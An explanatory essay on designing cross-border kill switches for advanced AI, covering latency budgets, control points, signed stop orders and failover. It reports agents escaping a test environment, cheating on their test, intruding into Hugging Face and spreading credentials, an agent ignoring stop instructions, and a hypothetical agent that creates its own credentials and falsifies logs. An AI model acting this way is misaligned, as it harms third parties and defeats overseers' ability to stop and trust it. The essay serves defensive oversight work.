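# Kill switches for advanced AI that must work across borders: design, time limits and legal authority

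## What has to be stopped, and where it runs

A kill switch for an advanced AI system is a standing arrangement for deliberately stopping it. The term covers the controls, the people who operate them and the authority they act on. *AI Kill Switches*, a 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares kill switches with the automatic systems that halt a refinery when conditions turn hazardous. Unlike a refinery, a leading AI model runs in many buildings at once, often in several countries, and some of the machines may belong to a company other than its developer.

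People might want to stop an advanced AI system because someone is misusing it, because it has malfunctioned, or because of a loss of control, meaning that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), separates loss of control from the other two because in cases of misuse and malfunction there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

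In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither stop rested on a law written for AI, because the first was an export control and the second was a private firm defending itself. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 23 July, would require large developers to maintain a shutdown capability. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a kill-switch requirement two years earlier, set up a panel to study one (The Indian Express, 2026). The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment,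 arguing, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

### The path of a request

When a user in Nairobi types a question to Claude on a laptop, the laptop sends the text to an access service, which checks the account, applies usage limits and may screen the request. (Filters on Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, diverted questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.) A router then passes the request to a data centre with spare capacity, possibly on another continent. There, a group of specialised chips holds a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and uses them to compute an answer. This computation is called inference. Training is the earlier and much larger computation that produced the weights.

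According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company served Claude through its own interface, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and ran it on three families of chips, partly to reach users around the world. So "Claude" at any given moment means some weight files in storage plus many running copies loaded from them, and other companies run some of the services through which people reach it.

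A network fault in December 2025 illustrates how separate these layers are. Requests to several Claude models failed for 78 minutes because a routing error dropped the traffic on its way to the servers, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). Users experienced an outage. A deliberate block at the same point would look much the same from outside but leave the running copies intact.

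An agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can take actions over many steps. The model only produces output. When it is asked to send an email, Perez explains, it outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries the request out. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how the parts are arranged in the agents that the company hosts for customers. In these agents, a control program called a harness calls the model repeatedly. Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services, are kept outside the sandbox. A log of every model call, tool call and result connects the parts and lets an engineer reconstruct the whole run.

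In the older design, all of this ran in one software container, so when the container stopped, the run stopped too. The newer design is sturdier, which customers want, but shutting down the sandbox does not necessarily stop the agent.

Because the program is conventional software, separate from the model, revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. But that works only for credentials somebody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators.

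A control point is any place where a stop can take effect, from the access service down to the chips and their power supply. Each has an owner, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the owner may not be the developer.

### Four targets

A kill switch may target a training run, a model offered as a service, an agent in the middle of a task, or copies of a model that other people hold. Stopping only one of these leaves much else running.

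A training run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Halting it stops work on the unfinished model, but models already on the market keep running. The run's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) also stay on disk, where anyone with access can run them or resume training from them.

The developer of a model offered as a service can end user access or stop inference. The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) rightly lists these as separate capabilities, because ending user access shuts out the public, but the company's own agents may still reach the same servers by an internal route. Stopping inference on every server halts those agents too, but it does not stop a training run in the same data center or a script that an agent has already launched on someone else's machine.

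A single agent is the narrowest target. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft claims the stop order works even when an agent tries to evade it. The model can still power other agents after such a stop, including a replacement for the one halted. The effects of the agent's past actions also persist. Perez mentions tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, which somebody has to close one by one.

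A developer can switch off its entire service without affecting copies of the weights that it licensed to a customer, that a thief took, or that it published for anyone to download. These copies are also hard to find. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues observe, the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a California state report on emergency shutdown powers covers halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, but acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

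### Throttle, suspend, shut down

Stops also differ in degree. Throttling a system reduces its capacity by allowing fewer answers per second, fewer users or fewer chips. Suspending it halts access temporarily. Shutting it down ends all running copies. The House bill uses the same three terms and also includes disabling a particular capability and moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. It doesn't define "suspend" or "shut down", which could make it hard for a company to tell whether it has complied.

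Shutting down a model does not delete it. Under the bill, a developer that receives an emergency order must preserve the model weights and telemetry (the system's operating records) because investigators will want both. Even a complete shutdown can therefore be reversed as long as someone keeps the weights and has the hardware to load them. The June order led to a suspension of this kind, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

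How severely to restrict a system and which part of it to restrict are separate choices. A company can shut down one agent without disturbing a million users, or throttle a whole service and inconvenience all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. To do that, officials need to know where the incident comes from, who owns the relevant control, how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

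### Capability, authority and evidence

Whether someone can stop a system, whether they are authorized to, and whether the facts justify it are separate questions, though discussions of kill switches tend to conflate them. Perez separates them and divides the third into what signals justify a stop and whose knowledge counts in interpreting those signals.

His simplest example is an escalator. Anyone is able and allowed to press the stop button in an emergency, and the danger is easy to see. Yet at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

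With AI, the ability to stop a system is more easily separated from the authority to do so. Perez describes how a stranger, just by copying the owner's display name, got an agent to delete its own files, give away its administrator rights and shut itself down. The shutdown worked, but the stranger had no authority to order it. In June, Anthropic was also technically able to cut access, and the dispute was over whether a narrow, already known way around the model's safeguards was enough evidence to justify doing so.

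Perez also tried to measure which piece is usually missing. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no stop occurred. Where a stop was possible but did not occur, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. The exact figures deserve little weight because language models did the classification and incidents such as deepfakes are very different from the emergencies that lawmakers have in mind. The split is still plausible, and it suggests that a law may grant the power to halt an agent before anyone has the technical means to do so.

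### Three cases

In case A, a cooperative developer offers a model worldwide and runs it on servers in its own country and two others, partly in data centres owned by cloud companies. It holds the weights, controls the main access service and has staff who will act on an order. Most of the capability needed to stop the model exists. The remaining work is to make sure that every region stops and that someone confirms it, and to settle which government's order applies to servers outside its territory. Anthropic was close to this case in June, when it objected to the order but carried it out.

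In case B, a developer's own agents misbehave during testing. Closing the public service would achieve nothing, since no customer is using them. The developer controls the machines the agents are supposed to run on, but the agents may have reached others, and the developer may be slow to find out. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Agents can also get out through someone's mistake. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu contrasts OpenAI's agents, which exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, with Claude models that got into three outside companies after a vendor gave them internet access by mistake. The executive writing in TechRadar is probably right that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the Claude incidents, but a stop is meant to end incidents that prevention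 missed.

Case C is a licensed or stolen copy running on somebody else's hardware. If the copy is stolen, there is no licence holder to contact. Colgan and colleagues sketch the licensed version, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It also creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

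### Why not just unplug it?

Abruptly shutting an agent down is sometimes the right answer. Early in 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave as intended, watched her agent delete her emails in bulk. It kept deleting them despite repeated instructions to stop, until she did what Fortune (2026) called the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. This was a suitable response because there was only one agent, its owner was watching, and an abrupt halt was unlikely to make matters worse.

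A frontier model in public service meets none of those conditions. Its copies run in many data centres, with backup systems designed to keep them running through this kind of interruption. Some systems run on computing power outside US jurisdiction, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. Other things also depend on the model, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that business workflows could break overnight. Chemical plants have a more dangerous version of this problem, because an abrupt halt can release the gas that the operators meant to contain. Engineers there shut the plant down in a set order to reach a safe state, in which neither the stopped system nor anything depending on it does further harm.

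In case A, cutting the power gains little, because the developer can stop inference with less damage. In case B it may be the best first move, since few outsiders depend on a test cluster. But it will not remove anything the agents have left on other people's machines. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in case C, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down the software. Even there, they call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

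## Setting the time limit

Shutdown latency is the time from the first sign of danger to confirmation that the system has stopped. Lawmakers can set a limit on it by estimating how fast harm would grow, deciding how much harm is tolerable, and calculating how long it would take to reach that level. If they picked a figure without these steps, such as five minutes or an hour, nobody could tell whether it was too lax for a dangerous system or needlessly expensive for a less dangerous one.

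### How fast harm grows

The time limit is easiest to set when harm builds up at a steady rate. If an agent is making $100,000 in fraudulent payments a minute and its owner can afford to lose $1 million, the owner has ten minutes to stop it.

Harm that spreads has to be stopped sooner. Suppose an agent keeps launching copies of itself and their number doubles every ten minutes. One copy becomes about 69 if the stop takes 61 minutes, and about nine if it takes 31. The time available is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the largest acceptable growth factor, so even someone prepared to accept a thousand copies has only about 100 minutes.

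Nearly all the harm from stolen weights comes when the transfer finishes. Until then the thief has an incomplete model, and afterwards nothing the developer does to its own servers will get the copy back. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (eight trillion bits), and the thief has the whole connection and doesn't compress the files, copying them out of a data centre takes about 2 hours 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

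So the shutdown target for the same theft could be two hours or one minute, depending on the speed of the outbound connection, which the developer controls. Capping the connection at 100 megabits per second would stretch the transfer to about 22 hours. Slowing the harm this way may be much cheaper than making the shutdown faster.

Real incidents are less regular. Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents found a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials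 where other agents could find them. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07, and within the next 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

A stop within 20 minutes of the first leak might have kept those credentials from spreading. A stop ten hours after the leak would have been too late for that but could still have prevented most of the intrusion. Averages from this incident would be a misleading basis for a target, because 44 per cent of the recovered actions fell on 11 July alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

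### A latency budget

A latency budget divides the time allowed for a stop among its steps. Here is one with illustrative figures for case A, the cooperative developer with servers in three countries.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring software raises an alarm | 5 min |
| Verify | Engineers check whether the alarm is real | 30 min |
| Decide | Someone with authority orders the stop | 20 min |
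| Transmit | The order reaches servers in all three countries | under 1 s |
| Execute | The servers stop running the model | 1 min |
| Confirm | Staff check that every region has stopped | 5 min |
| Total | | about 61 min |

Verification and decision, which people carry out, take 50 of the 61 minutes. Halving that time would save 25 minutes, while halving the time for detection, transmission, execution and confirmation combined would save five and a half. Even instantaneous execution would save only one minute. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second. Borders could add much more at the decision step, where waiting for a legal request to another country could turn 20 minutes into months.

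In the copying example, this budget stops the theft before it is complete only on the slowest connection. At 1 gigabit per second, a little under half the terabyte has been copied after 61 minutes. At 10 gigabits, the copy finishes while the engineers are still verifying the alarm, and at 100 gigabits it finishes before the alarm sounds.

Preparation can shorten verification. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack on its systems, it first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to a model on its own hardware and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), did in hours what would usually take days. A team that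 has chosen and tested its tools beforehand won't lose time switching tools in an emergency.

### When the clock starts and stops

According to the forensic summary that the security specialist Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, noze reports. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July.

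OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its research systems on 19 July, but at first nobody at the company connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI therefore traced the attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

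How long did the stop take? Any of these answers is defensible:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First recovered action, 9 July 02:28 | Last action against Hugging Face, 13 July 14:14 | 4 days 12 h |
| First internal data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July 04:38 | Last action against Hugging Face, 13 July 14:14 | 2 days 10 h |
| OpenAI's alarm, 19 July 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs, 19 July 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
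| OpenAI's alarm, 19 July 12:03 | OpenAI shuts down a leftover version of the model, 29 July | about 10 days |
| An earlier OpenAI alarm, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs, 19 July 17:37 | about 22 days |

In the case in the last row, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders linked it to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and restricted access, then resumed testing on 7 July. An internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

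It is safer to start the clock at the first recorded alarm that turns out to concern the incident than to wait until staff accept that an alarm is real. Waiting would let a developer ignore alarms for weeks and still report a short latency. Starting at the first relevant alarm counts any delay after a missed alarm, without penalizing anyone for false alarms.

The end of the time limit needs as careful a definition as the start. At 17:37 on 19 July OpenAI only began to stop the runs. In the five and a half hours since the alarm, agents had read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which responders deleted more than seven hours later. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the model family was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found another version running. In its letter of 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) sensibly asked for separate times for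 when the test started, when the agent gained access to the internet and to Hugging Face, and when OpenAI had fully stopped it. Casar later complained that OpenAI had still not explained what happened to the credentials and data the models took. Someone holding those credentials could use them long after the last agent had stopped.

A target should also specify the share of occasions on which the stop must meet it, expressed as a percentile, because an average can hide a rare long delay, such as a night when nobody answers the phone. All three of OpenAI's alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend, and about two-thirds of the recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

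Setting a percentile for each step does not guarantee the same percentile for the total. If each of the six steps in the budget finishes on time in 95 per cent of emergencies, and the delays are independent, all six finish on time in only about 74 per cent (0.95 to the sixth power). The total may stay within the budget more often than that, because a quick step can make up for a slow one. But delays tend to coincide, since the engineer who verifies and the manager who decides are likely to be asleep at the same time.

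For case A, a usable target might be to confirm that the last region has stopped within 61 minutes of the first alarm, at any hour, in at least 95 of 100 emergencies. The result then depends on the slowest country, so a developer cannot take credit for stopping only the other two.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

After the July incident, OpenAI adopted a time limit of its own. Its monitors examine models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. It expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these targets, the pause could begin as late as an hour after the activity surfaces.

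The more important change is that staff now pause by default when in doubt, so nobody has to persuade others to stop while the harm continues. In case A, the same default would remove the separate 20-minute decision and cut the total to about 41 minutes without faster machinery. It is easier to adopt for internal tests, though, because no customers lose service when staff pause one by mistake.

On 2 September OpenAI wrote to Casar and fellow House Democrat Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) that the company's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems and milder responses to less severe ones. OpenAI is also working on a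 way to end tests automatically when paged staff do not respond.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, and it did not give Casar and Matsui the logs they had asked for. The staff also might not have acted on the alert, since they received one in June and let the run continue.

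A later stop went further than the 30-minute rule requires. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September the company had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A 30-minute check that settles whether one alarm is false can't also settle whether the safeguards around every other run are good enough.

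### Trading firms and their kill functions

Financial markets faced fast automated harm much earlier. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent unintended orders into the stock market for about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

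Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing new software from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. A tested way to halt all trading would have let them stop trading before they had diagnosed the fault.

In Europe, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It also requires real-time monitoring to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. In the United States, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight had violated, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits before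 they reach the market.

Even here, the limit in seconds applies only to detection, and the remaining steps must happen "immediately". Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades, much as stopping an agent doesn't undo its past actions. Trading firms have an advantage that AI developers mostly lack, because software can check by itself whether a position exceeds a preset limit, whereas an agent's odd behaviour often needs interpretation.

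### Does any AI law set a limit in minutes?

No AI law or technical standard appears to set a time limit for stopping a model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but sets no deadline for doing so. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has also been able since 2 August to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

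The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. A daily fine gives a company a strong reason to comply within a day but much less reason to comply within an hour. The 90-minute deadline that US officials gave Anthropic in June was a demand in a single case.

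Legislators have been more willing to set deadlines for reporting incidents than for stopping systems. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single statutory time limit for stopping would be hard to justify, because the time in the copying example varies so much with the connection. A law could instead require each developer to derive a target for each system, publish its definitions and show that the system meets the target.

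### Stopping before anyone checks

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Where harm happens faster than people can review an alarm, software has to stop the system first and leave people to review the stop afterwards. Whether stopping first is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the alarm is true, the harm *h* per minute if it is, the minutes *t* that review would take, and the cost *c* of a wrongful stop.

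Waiting costs *h·t* if the alarm is true, so its expected cost is *p·h·t*. Stopping at once costs *c* if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is *(1 − p)·c*. The rule is therefore to stop before review if

*p·h·t > (1 − p)·c*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *c / (c + h·t)*.

For the agent making fraudulent payments of $100,000 a minute, *h·t* is $5 million if verification and decision take 50 minutes. If a wrongful stop costs $2 million, an automatic stop is justified once the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Cutting the review to ten minutes raises the threshold to 67 per cent, so fewer alarms justify an automatic stop.

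The rule assumes that harm accumulates steadily, that the stop works at once and that the reviewers reach the right answer. If someone is stealing a model's weights and would finish copying them during the review, the value of the whole model should replace *h·t*. The cost of a wrongful stop may also depend on *t*, because a service that software halts by mistake stays down until reviewers clear it. If that cost is strictly proportional to the length of the review, *t* cancels out of the comparison, and a slow review is no longer a reason to stop first.

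Estimating *c* is probably the hardest part. It includes more than lost revenue, since hospitals or utilities may depend on the service. Perez points out that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. If the design is careless, attackers who learn which signals trigger an automatic stop could also use them to take the service down.

### Ten false alarms a day

People tend to overestimate *p*, the chance that any given alarm is true, because they think about how reliably the monitor catches emergencies and forget how rare emergencies are. Suppose a monitor raises ten false alarms a day and a true emergency happens once a year. Even if the monitor never misses an emergency, it produces 3,650 false alarms for each real one, so *p* is about 0.03 per cent.

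At that rate, an automatic stop is justified only if the harm during review would exceed 3,650 times the cost of a wrongful stop. If a wrongful stop costs $2 million, as above, the harm would have to exceed $7.3 billion. For most alarms on most systems, automatically shutting down the whole service would do more damage than it prevented.

Leaving everything to people also has drawbacks. Checking ten alarms a day at 30 minutes each would take five hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms, and staff who have dismissed a thousand alarms are liable to dismiss the next one even if it is real. Under a default like OpenAI's, if staff failed to rule out even 5 per cent of the false alarms in time, they would pause something about every two days.

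Better evidence helps more than faster checking. Suppose a separate detector reacts to 90 per cent of true emergencies but only 1 per cent of false alarms. If it also reacts to an alarm, the chance of a real emergency rises from 0.03 to 2.4 per cent. If another equally good detector reacts too, the chance rises to 69 per cent. This works only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, and somebody has to combine their results. During the July attack, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, noze reports, but the company did not combine them in time.

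### Graded responses

The cost of a wrongful action varies widely, so there are options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. Rearranging the rule gives the largest cost worth risking at each level of evidence. The figures below again assume $5 million of harm during a 50-minute review.

| Evidence | Chance the alarm is true | Largest cost worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.03% | about $1,400 |
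| Two detectors agree | 2.4% | about $123,000 |
| Three detectors agree | 69% | about $11 million |

A single alarm justifies only a response that costs almost nothing, such as saving the logs and slowing outbound transfers from one machine. When two detectors agree, software might suspend the agent concerned or throttle part of the service. The $2 million stop becomes worthwhile when all three agree. Requiring all three would miss 19 per cent of true emergencies, so people must still review the weaker alarms and be able to order a stop themselves. If a milder response would prevent only part of the harm, the company should count only that part when it applies the rule.

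The AI Kill Switch Act follows a similar progression. Its framework would run from an "initial slow down to a full shutdown", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. How the early steps affect the time available matters more than the order of the steps. Suppose a thief is copying the terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second, and after five minutes the first alarm automatically cuts the connection to 100 megabits per second. The thief already has 375 gigabytes, but copying the remaining 625 would take almost 14 hours, ample time for the other 56 minutes of the budget. At an initial speed of 100 gigabits per second, the copy would finish before the alarm, and only a cap already in place would help.

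## Building the stop: controls from user access to the server rack

Once a manager has ordered a stop, the developer needs controls that carry it out in every region. Engineers design large online services to survive the loss of a machine, a building or a whole region. The software that keeps a service running after an accident will also keep it running after a deliberate stop, unless somebody disables it first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls a stop relatively straightforward technically, provided the AI system is confined to data centres. That is right for a single machine but understates the difficulty of stopping a service designed to recover from failures.

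### Six control points

The developer and its cloud providers hold six main control points between them. The speeds below are rough estimates and assume that staff have the commands ready.

| Control point | Who holds it | How fast | What it misses | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer, plus each cloud company that offers the model | Seconds to minutes | Internal users, and agents already at work | Every customer's service |
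| Credentials and tool connections | Whoever issued them: developer, customer or outside service | Seconds to an hour or more | Credentials nobody knows about, and tasks already under way | Other programs that use the same credential |
| Inference processes | Developer, or the cloud company that runs the model | Seconds to a minute | Scripts and agent programs on other machines | Internal tools that rely on the same servers |
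| Job scheduler | Developer or cloud company | Seconds for each cluster | Copies already running, and other clusters | Automatic repair of healthy services |
| Network | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Computation inside the isolated machines | Monitoring, and any stop order sent over the same network |
| Power to machines | Data-centre operator | Seconds for each machine | Copies elsewhere, and everything agents have already done | Other customers' work, and unsaved evidence |

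Blocking user access is easy to reverse, but it disrupts customers immediately. A model sold through two cloud companies has at least four access routes: the developer's public service, one service at each cloud company, and the internal route used by the developer's staff and agents. Blocking only the public service leaves the others open.

How quickly a revoked credential stops working depends on how services check it. Some look it up every time, so revocation takes effect at the next request. Others accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer again. Amazon's cloud issues temporary credentials that last an hour by default. To end them sooner, an administrator has to add a rule that rejects every credential issued before a given time. Without that rule, the wait could use up almost all of the 61 minutes in case A's latency budget.

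Agents also pass credentials on to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This is better than finding them one by one, but it doesn't help with an account that an agent opened for itself on an outside service, because that account's credential doesn't derive from anything the developer issued.

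Operators can also intervene more narrowly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and its tools and can pause an action, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, defer it or roll it back. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms it. The core program reached its decisions in a few microseconds, but Tallam has yet to test the whole system on live agents.

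The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, keeps as many copies of the model running as operators have specified. If an engineer ends a copy's inference process by hand, the scheduler starts a replacement. It is better to set the required number to zero and let the scheduler end the copies itself. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, by default gives each copy 30 seconds to finish before forcing it to stop. Another program may still raise the number when requests pile up, or restore the number in the company's configuration files, so the engineer has to change those settings too.

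Isolating the network cuts the machines off but leaves them running, which preserves the contents of memory for investigators. Operators have to block internal connections as well as the internet. In the July incident, as Perez notes, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Blocking only the internet would have left that channel open. Many firewalls also let existing connections continue after a rule change, so operators have to close those separately.

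Switching off the machines is the surest way to end computation on them. Most servers contain a small management computer that can cut their power remotely even if the main system has stopped responding. Perez warns, though, that a power cut may corrupt the logs, so it makes sense as a last step, or as the step to take when the others have failed. (Cutting the supply to a whole building is usually out of the developer's hands.)

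### An order that nobody can forge or replay

Anyone who forged a stop order could cut off the service for millions of people. The usual protection is a digital signature. The manager's device combines the text of the order with a secret key to produce the signature, and every region holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If someone changes a word of the order, the check fails.

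A signature shows who issued an order, but not that the order is new. An attacker could record a genuine stop order during a drill and send it again during a working day. Replaying an old resume order would be worse, since it could restart a dangerous system minutes after the stop. Numbering the orders prevents both. Each region stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher, so once stop order 41 has taken effect, a replay of resume order 38 does nothing. An expiry time on each order also keeps a delayed one from taking effect the next day.

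Perez adds that the receiving system should check whether the sender is authorized to order that particular intervention. An on-call engineer's key might be enough to suspend one agent but not to stop the service in three countries. Restarting can reasonably require more signatures than stopping, because restarting by mistake could bring the danger back, while the harm from a mistaken stop is an outage.

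The order also needs a route that the stop itself won't cut. In October 2021 a maintenance command accidentally cut the links between Facebook's data centres. By the company's account, the failure also broke many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to fix it. The backup network for reaching the equipment was down too, so the company had to send people to the buildings, and the outage lasted about six hours. A developer that sends stop orders over the network it may have to isolate could lock itself out in the same way.

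Attackers may also target the stop mechanism. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent with administrator rights might reach an emergency control in much the same way. The control channel therefore needs its own network links, login accounts and machines, and the model's servers should only be able to receive and acknowledge orders on it.

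A data centre could be set up to stop a model even if the order to stop never arrives. Railways used a similar rule in the nineteenth century, when crews warned the next train by fixing small explosive charges to the rail. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if no other signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. In a data centre, the software would receive a warning that a stop may be coming, and would stop the model if it received nothing further within, say, five minutes. Expiring permissions go further, because the model can run only while they are regularly renewed, even when there has been no warning.

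The people who carry out the stop shouldn't need the model either. If engineers rely on it to summarise alarms, search logs or write commands, stopping it takes away those tools when they need them most. They need written procedures, phone numbers and a way to read the logs that all work with the model switched off. Perez would also require the supervising authority to be able to act without the systems it may order stopped.

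### How failover defeats a stop

Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed machine or region to a healthy one. Suppose the developer in case A runs 1,000 copies of its model, with 500 in its own country, 300 in a second and 200 in a third. The stop order reaches the first two countries but not the third, perhaps because someone forgot to add a new data centre to the list. The router detects that two regions have stopped responding and sends their users to the third. The scheduler there starts more copies on spare machines until the region is full, at 400 copies.

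The developer has ended 800 copies, and the service still has 40 per cent of its old capacity. Staff at headquarters may not notice, because their own region has stopped. A check made too early can also miss the problem, because a new copy of a large model may take several minutes to load its weights. The third country might have 200 copies running one minute after the order and 400 ten minutes later. Checks therefore have to cover every region and continue for longer than a new copy takes to start.

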